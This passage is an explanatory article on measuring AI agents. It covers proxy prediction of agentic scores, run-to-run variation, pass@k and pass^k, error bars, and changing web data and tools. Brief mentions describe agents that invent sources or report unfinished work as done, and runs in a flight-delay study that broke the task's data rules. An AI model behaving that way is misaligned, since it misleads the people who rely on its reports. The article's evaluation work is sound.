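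4. Choose 100 questions, some by relevance alone and the rest by relevance multiplied by leverage.
5. Fit a linear formula for each of the two groups that turns results on its questions into an agentic score. Because the agentic scores are themselves noisy, recalculate them on 300 random resamples of the agentic tasks and fit the formulas to all of these.
6. Predict the missing model's score as a weighted average of the two formulas' results, and compare it with the real score.

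Song and colleagues repeated this with each of the 14 models set aside in turn. Doing so is essential with so many questions and so few models. Even if none of the 44,000 questions were related to agentic ability, roughly 1% of them, or over 400, would by chance have a correlation of at least 0.7, positive or negative, with agentic scores across 13 models. These questions would fit the 13 models very well but fail on the fourteenth. Lasso, a standard method, showed this problem, with an average ρ of 0.99 on the models used for fitting and 0.46 on those set aside. For PACE, the figures were 0.91 and 0.81.

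| Agentic benchmark | Average error (points) | ρ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.77 | 0.79 | 83.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.09 | 0.67 | 78.5% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.23 | 0.89 | 85.4% |
| SWT-bench | 5.12 | 0.89 | 90.1% |
| Average | 3.80 | 0.81 | 84.4% |

Predictions for SWE-bench Verified had the smallest error but ranked the models least accurately, probably because the models' scores were close together. Lasso's predictions on that benchmark had an average error of 2.82 points but a ρ of only 0.15. A small error is therefore weak evidence that a proxy can distinguish between models.

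Song and colleagues estimate that predicting agentic scores from single-answer tests costs about a hundredth as much as getting equally good predictions from a random sample of the agentic tasks. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, questions from 16 of the 19 source tests cost less than 2 cents each, compared with $1.19 for a SWE-bench Verified task. The saving applies only to new models, because the fitting requires full agentic results for the first 14.

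The method did predict scores for models outside the fitting set, but most of them had a closely related model inside it. The 14 models include Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT 5.2 and its Codex version, and two versions each of Kimi and MiniMax. A model from a new developer would be a harder test. Song and colleagues fitted a separate proxy for each of the four benchmarks, so they didn't test whether a proxy works for a benchmark it wasn't fitted to. All the agentic scores come from a single harness, OpenHands.

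### Why chosen questions can work when averages fail

An average gives every question the same weight, including those that have nothing to do with agentic work. Suppose three models take a test of 100 questions, of which only ten depend on a skill that agents need:

| Model | Right on the ten | Right on the other 90 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| B | 5 | 76 | 81 |
| C | 2 | 80 | 82 |

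C has the highest total score, but A leads by a wide margin on the ten useful questions. A test can therefore correlate weakly with agentic scores overall even when some of its questions correlate strongly.

Questions can help predict an agentic score even if they don't resemble the agentic task. For SWE-bench Verified, which tests code repair from text alone, 63 of PACE's 100 questions came from tests of visual puzzles and web pages. Song and colleagues suggest that most of the models could already handle the code-writing questions, while the visual ones still distinguished the leading models. If so, the questions may indicate which models are strong in general without measuring the skills that code repair needs. The prediction would then fail for a model whose developer had concentrated on visual puzzles.

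Choosing individual questions may not explain all of the difference between PACE and the weaker results. Song and colleagues also used finished models for both the single-answer and agentic tests, whereas Qin and colleagues compared base models with finished ones. Predicting the same 14 models' agentic scores from their overall scores on the 19 tests would show how much choosing individual questions adds.

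### When a proxy is good enough

A proxy is best used to track a model during training. A base model can't yet carry out an agentic task from start to finish, so a proxy may be the only measure available, and developers want frequent results more than exact ones. The proxy's error is probably also similar across successive versions of one model, so much of it cancels when a developer compares them. Neither study followed a model through training, so developers should check the proxy against full agentic runs when they can. They should also keep the proxy's questions out of the training data, since a model could improve on 100 known questions without becoming a better agent.

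A proxy can also help narrow a long list of models before full testing, but it is too imprecise for the final choice. An average of 84.4% of pairs in the right order means that about 14 of the 91 pairs among 14 models are in the wrong order, and the mistakes are likely to be between models with similar scores. Deployment decisions also depend on behavior that a predicted score doesn't measure, such as whether the agent deletes files, invents sources or reports unfinished work as done.

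A proxy of this kind is useless for comparing harnesses. The model answers the questions without a harness, so the prediction is the same whichever harness it later uses. GPT 5.5's scores on FrontierFinance differed by 22.8 points between two harnesses, so any single prediction would be off by at least 11.4 points for one of them.

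## Repeating runs and measuring chance variation

An evaluator who repeats an agentic test with the same model, harness and questions will usually get a different score, so a small gap between two agents can be luck. To see how large the effect is, imagine an agent taking a test of 450 questions, as many as in the private test set of version 2 of the Finance Agent Benchmark. The agent has a 95% chance of solving each of 270 questions (60% of the test) and a 30% chance of solving each of the other 180. Its true score, the average over unlimited runs, is

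0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.69

or 69%. A single run could easily give 67% or 71%.

Real tests contain a similar mixture. *AgentLens* (2026) reports an experiment in which the model GLM-5.1 attempted 32 coding test cases five times each under the same configuration. It passed 15 cases every time and failed one every time. It passed the other 16 on some attempts and failed them on others, and these cases produced all of the variation in the pass rate.

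### Why identical runs differ

The most familiar cause of variation between runs is sampling. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory every run should be the same.

In practice, rounding can change a model's output even at temperature 0. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 comes to 1.00, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) comes to 1.01. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. If two tokens have almost the same probability, rounding can change which one ranks higher. Bjarnason and colleagues list batching, parallel processing and hardware-specific optimisations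 among the reasons temperature 0 doesn't give identical output.

Tools add variation even when the data and machines stay the same. A search might finish just before a time limit in one run and just after it in the next, so in the second run the model gets an error message instead of a document. An LLM judge can also give the same answer different scores, but this seems to matter less. In the GLM-5.1 experiment, 60.5% of the variance in the overall score came from whether the agent's work passed formal verification.

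A tiny difference between two runs can grow over an episode. Bjarnason and colleagues give an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to let programmers loop over the pages of a Paginator, a component that splits long lists into pages. Qwen3-32B attempted it twice at temperature 0. Its first 93 tokens were the same both times, but it continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" in the first run and "Let me check the Django source code" in the second. It then searched a single file in the first run and a whole folder in the second. In the first run, it ended up putting new code in the wrong place, which broke the program, and in the second it solved the task.

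The change in wording was harmless in itself, but it led to a different tool call, whose result became part of every later context. Bjarnason and colleagues found that pairs of runs typically diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory.

Such differences have less room to grow when the model gives a single short answer. *Flippin' heck* (Klement, 2026) describes a study in which Gemini 3.1 Flash read the management discussion in the quarterly reports of the 100 largest US companies, then recommended buying, holding or selling each share. When the model ran again on the same text, its recommendation changed in about 11% of cases. For transcripts of earnings calls, the figure was about 9%. The model may have reasoned in different words each time, but the evidence stayed the same, and with only three possible recommendations, many different lines of reasoning lead to the same one. In an agentic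 episode, a different search returns different documents, so two runs can soon be working from different evidence.

### Sixty thousand coding episodes

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified. They used three models: Qwen3-32B, a version of it trained for coding called DeepSWE-preview, and the much larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in two harnesses, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, in which DeepSWE-preview had been trained. For each combination of model and harness, they did ten runs at the temperature the model's developers suggest and ten at temperature 0. This produced 60,000 episodes containing 1.88 million tool calls.

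The table gives the average score over ten runs and the standard deviation between runs:

| Model and harness | Suggested temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
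| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across the twelve configurations. A single run of DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym could have scored anywhere from 31.6% to 37.0%. The standard deviation is the better measure of this variation because, unlike the gap, it doesn't tend to grow with the number of runs.

Temperature 0 did not reduce the standard deviation in any configuration. It only made runs diverge later. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token moved from 5 to 56. Temperature 0 also cut that model's score from 31.4% to 20.4%, while Devstral-2's scores hardly changed. Using temperature 0 to make a test repeatable may therefore weaken the agent without making the test repeatable.

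If chance affects each task independently, a standard deviation of 1.5 points implies that two runs give different results on about 22% of the 500 tasks. Most of these differences cancel out in the total. This is about twice the rate for the share recommendations, although the models and tasks are too different for a close comparison.

Variation between runs depends on how many tasks the agent solves in some runs but not others, so it may be smaller for current models. An agent that averages 95% on 500 tasks can't have a standard deviation above about 1 point. However, both harnesses in the study kept the whole conversation in the context, whereas many harnesses now summarise old material during long episodes. Bjarnason and colleagues left the effect of summarising on variation to future work.

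### Any attempt and every attempt

Repeated runs also make it possible to estimate pass@k (at least one of k attempts succeeds) and pass^k (all k succeed). With N tasks, m attempts at each and cᵢ successes on task i, the estimators are

pass@k = (1/N) × Σ [1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

pass^k = (1/N) × Σ [C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The formulas consider every possible group of k attempts. Suppose an agent solves a task in three of ten attempts, and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three attempts from ten. In 35 of them all three attempts fail, so the task contributes 85/120, or 71%, to pass@3. Only one choice contains all three successes, so it contributes 1/120, or 0.8%, to pass^3. The simpler calculation 0.3³ would give 2.7%. That shortcut is too high on average, because chance variation in the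 observed success rate raises the cube more when it is upward than it lowers it when it is downward.

For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, Bjarnason and colleagues report a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 would be 0.5%. The measured figures are much closer together because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others.

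Two agents with similar average pass rates can differ in pass@5 and in consistency. At temperature 0, Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 35.4%, only a point above DeepSWE-preview's. With a pass@5 of about 60%, it could solve more of the tasks than DeepSWE-preview, but less consistently.

In the 450-question example,

pass@3 = 0.6 × (1 − 0.05³) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7³) ≈ 86%

pass^3 = 0.6 × 0.95³ + 0.4 × 0.3³ ≈ 53%

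An evaluator can't calculate either figure from the average score alone. Treating every question as having a 69% chance would give 97% and 33%.

### Two sources of error

The standard error of a score is the typical distance between it and the score that unlimited sampling would give. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance behind it into two parts. One comes from the choice of questions, since another set of 450 equally suitable questions might happen to contain more easy ones. The other comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. With D for the variance between questions in their chance of success, and R for the average variance between runs on a single question, the standard error for r runs of N questions is

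SE = √((D + R/r) / N)

For the example, the two variances are

D = 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.69)² + 0.4 × (0.30 − 0.69)² ≈ 0.101

R = 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.30 × 0.70 ≈ 0.113

The standard deviation between runs is √(R/450), or 1.6 points. The standard error is 2.2 points for one run and 1.8 for three. More runs reduce only the R/r term, where r is the number of runs, so the standard error never falls below 1.5 points.

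*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting the relative size of the two parts as an intraclass correlation, which in its simplest form is D/(D + R), or 0.47 here. A value near 1 would mean that an agent solves the same tasks in each run, and a value near 0 would mean that its successes fall on different tasks from run to run.

The error must include D when the score is used to judge how well an agent answers financial questions in general. A firm that needs an agent to prepare the same 450 reports every quarter can ignore D, because it cares only about those reports.

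Vals AI's *Methodology* leaves out D for benchmarks run several times, including version 2 of the Finance Agent Benchmark. It divides the standard deviation of the three run scores by √3. In the example, this would give a standard error of about 0.9 points, half the 1.8 points calculated when the choice of questions is included.

For benchmarks with one run, Vals AI instead uses the spread of scores across questions. These error bars reflect the randomness of the model's output, because luck on each question adds to the spread, although Vals AI says they do not. In the example, they would extend 2.2 points on either side. Going from one run to three would shrink the published error from 2.2 points to 0.9, but the real error for financial questions in general would fall only to 1.8.

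Three run scores are also too few to estimate a standard deviation well. About one time in five, the estimate will be less than half the true value. Wang recommends calculating the variance on each question and then averaging across questions, which uses far more of the information in the same runs. In his simulation of 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from run totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions.

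Chance variation is largest on small benchmarks. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) evaluated one of their trained models twice on every benchmark. The two scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks, but by about 11 points on FinanceAgent-Terminal, a variant of the Finance Agent Benchmark with only 50 tasks, where 11 points is five or six tasks.

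Raoof and colleagues attribute the 11-point gap to the small number of tasks. This is plausible if each evaluation was a single run. The model's reported score was 22.7%, so the difference between two runs could have a standard deviation of up to 8.4 points. But they usually averaged three runs. If they did so here, the standard deviation would be at most 4.8 points, and the gap would be hard to explain by chance alone. The agent also had access to live search tools, which may have returned different results.

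### Comparing two models on the same questions

Much of the error in each score cancels out when an evaluator compares two models on the same questions. Unusually hard questions lower both scores but change the difference between them much less. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends analyzing the differences on individual questions. For each question, the evaluator subtracts one model's average score from the other's to get dᵢ. The standard error of the difference between the models' overall scores is √(Var(d)/N) for N questions.

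Suppose a second agent also has a true score of 69%, and has the same chance as the first of answering correctly on all but 36 questions. Eighteen of these are easy for the first agent and hard for the second, and the reverse is true of the other eighteen. The table gives standard errors in points. The unpaired column gives the standard errors calculated as if the two scores came from separate sets of questions.

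| Runs per agent | One agent's score | Gap, unpaired | Gap, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Unlimited | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.9 |

Extra runs help much more with pairing, because pairing cancels most of the error from the choice of questions. Without pairing, that error dominates and extra runs soon stop helping. Wang found the same pattern in real results. For two typical models that score about 50% on HumanEval's 164 problems, he puts the smallest significant gap at 11 points without pairing or averaging over repeated answers, 8 points with either method, and 2 to 4 points with both.

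Wang also gives a rule of thumb for readers who have only the published scores. With one run per model, the paired standard error of the gap is about the same as the standard error of a single score, which is √(p(1 − p)/N) for a score of p. In the example, the paired error is 2.4 points and the single-score error is 2.2 points.

These errors are large compared with the gaps on Vals AI's leaderboard for version 2.1 of the Finance Agent Benchmark. If version 2.1 has 450 test questions and three runs per model, as version 2 did, and its errors are similar to those in the example, two models must be about 3 points apart (1.96 × 1.6) for the gap to be significant at the 5% level. Claude Fable 5.2, in first place with 69.47%, leads Gemini 4 Neon by only 0.91 points. The highest-placed model more than 3 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 is Gemini 3.8 Flash, in tenth place with 65.76%. The models in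 third to eighth place all scored between 67.16% and 67.85%, so their order is almost no evidence of which is better.

The real errors may be somewhat smaller, because the benchmark gives partial credit and such scores usually vary less than all-or-nothing ones. Vals AI could calculate the paired errors exactly from its results on individual questions, but readers can't do so from the totals alone.

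At the 5% level, about one in twenty comparisons between equally good models will look significant by chance, so making many comparisons can produce false positives. *evalci* (2026) reanalyses a public comparison of several models with a correction for this, and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant.

### How many runs to make

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true gap between two agents, the number of runs that each agent needs is

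n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to a power of 80%. Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with their study's median standard deviation of 1.5 points, an evaluator needs 2 runs per agent to detect a gap of 5 points, 9 for 2 points and 36 for 1 point. With one run each and a true gap of 2 points, the weaker agent would score higher about 17% of the time.

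This formula covers only the variation between runs, so it applies only to comparing agents on these particular tasks. Supporting a claim about other tasks also requires more questions. In the paired example, the error on the 450 questions never falls below 0.9 points, so no number of runs gives an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gap. Ten runs on about 1,100 questions would. Confirming a lead of 0.91 points, such as Claude Fable 5.2's over Gemini 4 Neon, would take roughly 10,000 questions with three runs each.

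If an evaluator has a budget of 1,350 episodes, running 1,350 questions once is better than running 450 questions three times, because the paired error is 1.4 points instead of 1.6. But experts have to write the extra questions, while extra runs take only computing time. One run per question also gives no information about consistency.

Some comparisons need many more runs. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examines methods that automatically improve an agent, where each independent run repeats the whole improvement process. In nine papers on such methods, the median reported margin was 3.4 points. Detecting a gap of that size takes 5 runs per method on SpreadsheetBench, 10 on OfficeQA, 19 on ALFWorld and 23 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. A quarter of the margins were 1.2 points or less, and detecting a gap of 1.2 points takes 33 to 181 runs.

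Chance variation can be just as large relative to the gap between agents when a team tests them on a single task of its own. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. The score was the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The typical standard deviation between runs of one pairing was 0.0107, more than the 0.0095 spread between the six pairings' averages. Comparisons based on three runs of each pairing put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Detecting the differences between agents would have taken about 39 to 113 runs of each.

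An evaluator should also fix the number of runs in advance and report the average score. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against choosing the best run after seeing the results, which inflates the score, as does choosing the best of several harnesses. In the 450-question example, the best of three runs averages 1.3 points above the true score, more than the gap between first and second place on the finance leaderboard.

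### Choosing a figure for the user

The mean, pass@1, suits someone who will ask each question once and use the answer. It predicts the share of answers that will be right, so the agent in the example should get about 69 out of 100 similar questions right. It is also the natural measure for comparing models.

Pass@k is the right figure only if the user can recognise a correct answer. A programmer with good tests can let an agent try three times and keep a version that passes, so 86% fairly describes what the agent can deliver. An analyst who gets three different growth rates and has no way to check them doesn't get the same benefit. If the analyst accepts only an answer that appears at least twice, and wrong answers never agree, the agent is right 68% of the time, slightly less than with one attempt. Voting makes a right answer almost certain on the easy questions, but on the hard ones the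 chance of at least two right answers out of three is only 22%.

In the flight-delay study, the agents could check their work on a labelled set of flights. Choosing the best of three attempts on that set raised the median final score by 0.0081 over a single attempt. A few attempts were enough to get a better program but far too few to rank the agents. Before choosing, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka rejected programs that broke the task's rules on the use of data. This was necessary because the 10 runs that broke the rules, out of 312, included the seven highest scores.

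When an agent repeats the same job without supervision, such as updating a weekly report, pass^k is more informative. The agent in the example has a high average, but it would get a question right on all three attempts (pass^3) only 53% of the time. Its pass^8 is 40%. Scores for different values of k aren't comparable, so Artificial Analysis' results for all three attempts at VIALS tasks can't be compared with the APEX-Agents results for all eight.

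Pass^k measures the chance of getting the same question right k times, not the chance of getting k different questions right. If a user gives the agent three questions chosen at random from the test, the chance that it gets all three right is about 0.69³, or 33%. This is lower than the 53% for one question asked three times because three different questions are more likely to include a hard one.

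## Keeping data, software and machines the same

Bjarnason and colleagues found that some variation between runs remains even when an evaluator holds everything else fixed. In practice, other things often change too. An agent could make exactly the same searches and tool calls in March and September and get different scores because the correct answer, the software or the machines had changed. Extra runs on the same day don't reveal this problem because they take place under much the same conditions.

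| What can change | Example | Does it affect single completions? |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | A company's latest share price | Yes, unless the question fixes a date or comes with its source |
| Web pages and search rankings | A useful page disappears or drops down the results | No, because the model sees only the prompt |
| Tools | A new version adds a search tool for company filings | No |
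| The hosted model, or the model that grades | A provider puts a new version behind an old name | Yes |
| Computing resources | The agent's program runs out of memory | Hardly, unless the grader has to run code the model wrote |

### One question with several correct answers

In finance, correct answers can change daily. *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that stores each question with a program for computing its answer and a rule for deciding whether a model's answer is close enough. The program requests data from a professional financial data service, then selects one value by row and field, to a specified number of decimal places.

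The text of a question never changes and can't contain a calendar date, so it uses phrases such as "the most recent trading day". Every day, an automatic job updates the dates in the program's request, runs the program and saves the result in a dated file. An evaluator scores each run against the file for the same date.

Writing the questions is also mostly automated. A program calls the data tools and lists the values it could extract from their responses. A language model rejects values that aren't worth asking about and writes the question text, but the program computes the answer. This produced 3,320 questions, from which Wang, Zhao and colleagues built a pool of 153 for tracking changes over time. All are in Chinese and concern shares, funds, indices or economic data. About 110 have an answer on any given day, because some ask about events that don't happen daily, such as large private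 share trades.

One question concerns the price change of a Hong Kong share with the code 01022. The table shows what would happen to a model that memorised the answer for 14 September 2026 and repeated it for the next two days:

| Date | Computed change (HK$) | Correct answer | Result for "−0.01" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September | −0.010 | −0.01 | Right |
| 15 September | +0.005 | +0.01 | Wrong |
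| 16 September | −0.005 | −0.01 | Right |

The price fell by only half as much on the third day as on the first, but the memorised answer is correct again because rounding to two decimals hides the difference.

Another question asks how many shares of the company with the code 08033 were traded in the latest trading session, meaning the latest one in which somebody traded. The answer was 372,000 on 14 September and 50,000 on both the 15th and the 16th. Nobody traded the shares on the 16th, so the program still returned the figure for the 15th. An agent that reports a zero for the 16th from a public page has therefore answered a different question.

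109 questions had an answer on all three days, and the answers to 76 of them (70%) changed at least once. Copying the previous day's answers would have failed on 66 of the 109 questions on the second day and 68 on the third.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested six models with web search but without the data service. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 76.7%, Claude Opus 5 76.2%, Step 5 Preview and GPT-6 Astra 74.5% each, GLM-5.3 73.3% and Kimi K3 70.9%. If this test had about 110 questions, the standard error of each score is around 4 points, so the ranking is unreliable. Several of the researchers also work for StepFun, which develops Step 5 Preview.

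Most of the mistakes came from using a different definition or source, not from too little searching. For example, some agents gave the yield on two-year Chinese government bonds as 1.247%, from a website that collects quotes, but the official figure was 1.2439%.

### Steady averages and changing results

Wang, Zhao and colleagues also followed three models on 85 questions from 14 to 16 September. They left out the 15th because the tool for reading web pages was down.

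| Model | Right on 14 September (of 85) | Became wrong | Became right | Right on 16 September (of 85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57 | 11 | 11 | 57 |
| Kimi K3 | 60 | 11 | 8 | 57 |
| GLM-5.3 | 59 | 12 | 10 | 57 |

DeepSeek scored 67.1% on both dates, but its result changed on 22 of the 85 questions. Changes in the correct answers don't seem to explain this. On the 56 questions whose correct answers differed between the two dates, DeepSeek went from 36 right to 42, while it got six fewer right on the 29 questions whose correct answers stayed the same.

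Results changed on 22% to 26% of the questions, depending on the model, and chance could explain most of this turnover. In Bjarnason and colleagues' coding tests, two runs of an agent with a typical spread in scores would differ on about 22% of tasks even with nothing changed between runs. Each model in the LiveSearch comparison ran only once per date, so the effect of chance can't be separated from that of changes in the web.

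On the 29 questions with unchanged answers, the three models together lost 14 correct results and gained none. Chance should produce gains as well as losses, so something the models shared, such as the search results, may have got worse. However, the models could have failed on the same few questions, which would make the 14 losses weaker evidence.

### How quickly web content changes

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a study of language models that search the web before grading an answer, measured how much search results change. About three months after its original searches, it repeated them for questions from two general-knowledge tests. It compared the top three links by dividing the number on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.47 for one test and 0.40 for the other. If two of the three links remained, the result would be 2/4, or 0.5, so typically a little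 under two remained. The grading method's error rate still stayed within its target, which suggests that the new pages were about as useful as the old ones.

Tools that return live data change more. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) repeated 246 recorded episodes on live servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Of the 938 calls that completed, only 33% had the same effect as before. Nearly all the others worked but returned something different, and only 0.4% failed because a tool or its data had clearly broken. An evaluator who looks only for error messages would miss almost all of these changes.

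The rate also depended on the subject. Software development tools reproduced 90% of their results, while searches of academic and government sources reproduced 19% to 25%. A live test could therefore become harder to repeat in some fields than in others. However, Kamiński and colleagues counted a result as reproduced only if it was identical, and many of the changed responses may still have contained what an agent needed.

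An evaluator can isolate the effect of changes in the web by grading the same saved answers again later. A price that was correct when the agent reported it may no longer match the page. *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday online tasks, regraded answers to 77 tasks after 20 and 30 days. Five repeated gradings of one set of answers gave scores between 85.52% and 86.26%, so a much larger fall after a delay would suggest that the web had changed, rather than that the judge had graded inconsistently.

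Even when a page hasn't changed, a website may also block an agent from seeing it. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark that uses versions of websites from different periods, cites anti-bot measures such as CAPTCHAs as one reason to avoid the live web.

### What each remedy gives up

| Remedy | What it keeps fixed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Timeless questions | The correct answer | Doesn't test current information, and models may know the answer |
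| Dated questions | The correct answer | Pages and rankings still change |
| Fixed document set | The answer and all the documents | Doesn't test search on the live web |
| Recomputed answers | The question and the method of answering it | Works only where a database holds the answer |
| Recorded tool responses | Everything the tools return | Valid new approaches can fail |

Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, uses questions whose answers don't change in MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of 1,000 tasks on 36 tool servers. In one task, the model must find Microsoft's share price at its 1986 stock-market launch and compare it with three other companies' prices. However, a model may have learned the answer in training.

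*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests how much such knowledge matters by asking about recent, obscure facts. Without tools, models answered fewer than 2% of its questions correctly. With search, they scored far lower than on older questions, and their ranking changed. People needed about as much searching as for BrowseComp, so the new questions don't seem much harder to research. Models probably get part of their high scores on older questions by using search to confirm what they already suspect.

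A question about recent events can have a fixed answer if it includes a date, as the questions in FrontierFinance do. But the date doesn't preserve the search results, so an agent that answers a question dated March in December may find pages written in April. *VistaHop* (2026), a benchmark that combines images with web search, adds dates where an answer may change and saves each query, its ranked results and the time. Its search service doesn't disclose which version of the ranking it uses. Researchers can check what an agent saw from the saved results, but they can't run a new agent on the old ranking.

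Recomputing answers, as LiveSearch does, keeps a question useful without an expert having to answer it again. But the test changes slightly every day, so two models' scores are comparable only if the models ran on the same date. The method also doesn't work for questions such as why Carvana's profit per car rose, because no database field contains the reason.

With recorded responses, the harness returns a saved result for a tool call instead of contacting the live service. Kamiński and colleagues score all models this way. An agent can reorder its calls or vary their arguments slightly, but a call with no close match in the recording returns an error. An agent that finds a new, valid way to do the task therefore fails, and its score understates its ability.

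Recordings could also favour models that work like the one that made them. Two models did much better on tasks written by their own model family. GPT-5.4 mini had an advantage of 28.2 points, and GLM-5.1 solved 71.9% of its family's tasks but 46.4% of the rest. But the average advantage across all models whose families had written tasks was only half a point, so this isn't a general problem in the benchmark.

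### BrowseComp-Plus and its fixed documents

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) moved BrowseComp from the live web to a fixed collection of documents. BrowseComp had questions and answers but no sources, so they first had to find pages that supported each answer. They gave OpenAI's o3 the question and the answer and asked it for a page supporting each clue. o3 failed on 124 of the 1,266 questions, and 137 more had at least one page that couldn't be downloaded. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005, and 830 passed.

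The agents also needed irrelevant documents to search through. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler searches, and Chen, Ma and colleagues added the pages these searches returned. The final collection has 100,195 documents. Each question has about six documents with evidence and 76 that look relevant but don't help.

Because the documents never change, an evaluator can replace the search program and measure the effect. Two such programs are BM25, which matches words, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which compares the meanings of texts.

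| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% |

The better search program raised every score and changed the ranking, and GPT-5 also needed slightly fewer searches with it. With BM25, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the two Claude models and GPT-4.1, but with the better program it scored lower than all three. An unannounced change to a live web search engine could have the same effect, and an evaluator might mistake it for a change in the models.

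The collection also lets researchers test a model with all the evidence supplied in its prompt. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly this way. Qwen3-32B answered 83.3% correctly, compared with only 10.4% when it had to search. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in finding the documents rather than reading them.

Evaluators who use the same fixed collection of documents also need to use the same tools, because the tools affect the score. The search tool showed only the first 512 tokens of each document. When GPT-4.1 could also open whole documents, its score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

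The main doubt about BrowseComp-Plus is whether results from such a small collection apply to the web. Chen, Ma and colleagues expanded the collection to 9.8 million pages. This is almost a hundred times the original size, although they call it about ten times larger. Qwen3-32B's score with the better search program fell from 10.4% to 7.1%, while its score with BM25 rose from 3.5% to 5.4%. They concluded that the collection's size doesn't affect the comparisons, but they tested only this model and another weak one, so the result is weak evidence about leading agents. *CORE* (2026), which tests a method for managing an agent's context, uses the original collection and also tests the same questions on an independent collection of 553 million documents.

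BrowseComp-Plus also keeps only 830 of BrowseComp's questions, leaving out the third whose evidence was hard to find or download. Scores on the two benchmarks therefore wouldn't be comparable even if nothing else differed.

### Private test sets

Once a benchmark's answers are public, developers may train on them, either deliberately or by using web data that contains them. A model can then score well without being able to do the work. Keeping the questions private prevents this, but it also stops outsiders from repeating the result.

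For version 2 of the Finance Agent Benchmark, Vals AI published the harness and 27 sample questions, offered another 450 for license, and kept the 450 test questions private. Anyone trying to confirm the leading score of 65.40% could run the harness on the 27 public questions, but the standard error would be about 9 points. Outsiders also can't check the private answers for mistakes like the apparent tax error in TaxEval.

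A benchmark can publish half of its tasks, as MCP-Atlas does. Scale AI reports each model's score on all 1,000 tasks and on the 500 public ones, so readers can work out the score on the private half. Of the 20 models in its comparison, 19 scored higher on the public tasks, and the average difference across all 20 was 5.6 points.

The public half is probably easier. Claude Opus 4.5 has a gap of 7.2 points and was already in the results when Scale AI announced the public release, so training on the public tasks probably doesn't explain its gap. A model with a much larger gap than those that came out before the release would still deserve suspicion.

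### When tools and graders change

Mak and colleagues ran APEX-Agents, the benchmark of simulated office projects, with the 5 June 2026 version of its tools, which had nine servers. A revision on 16 July added two more, one for company filings and one for a financial data service that charges for online access. The public leaderboard uses the latest servers and the highest reasoning setting, so Mak and colleagues warn that their scores aren't directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

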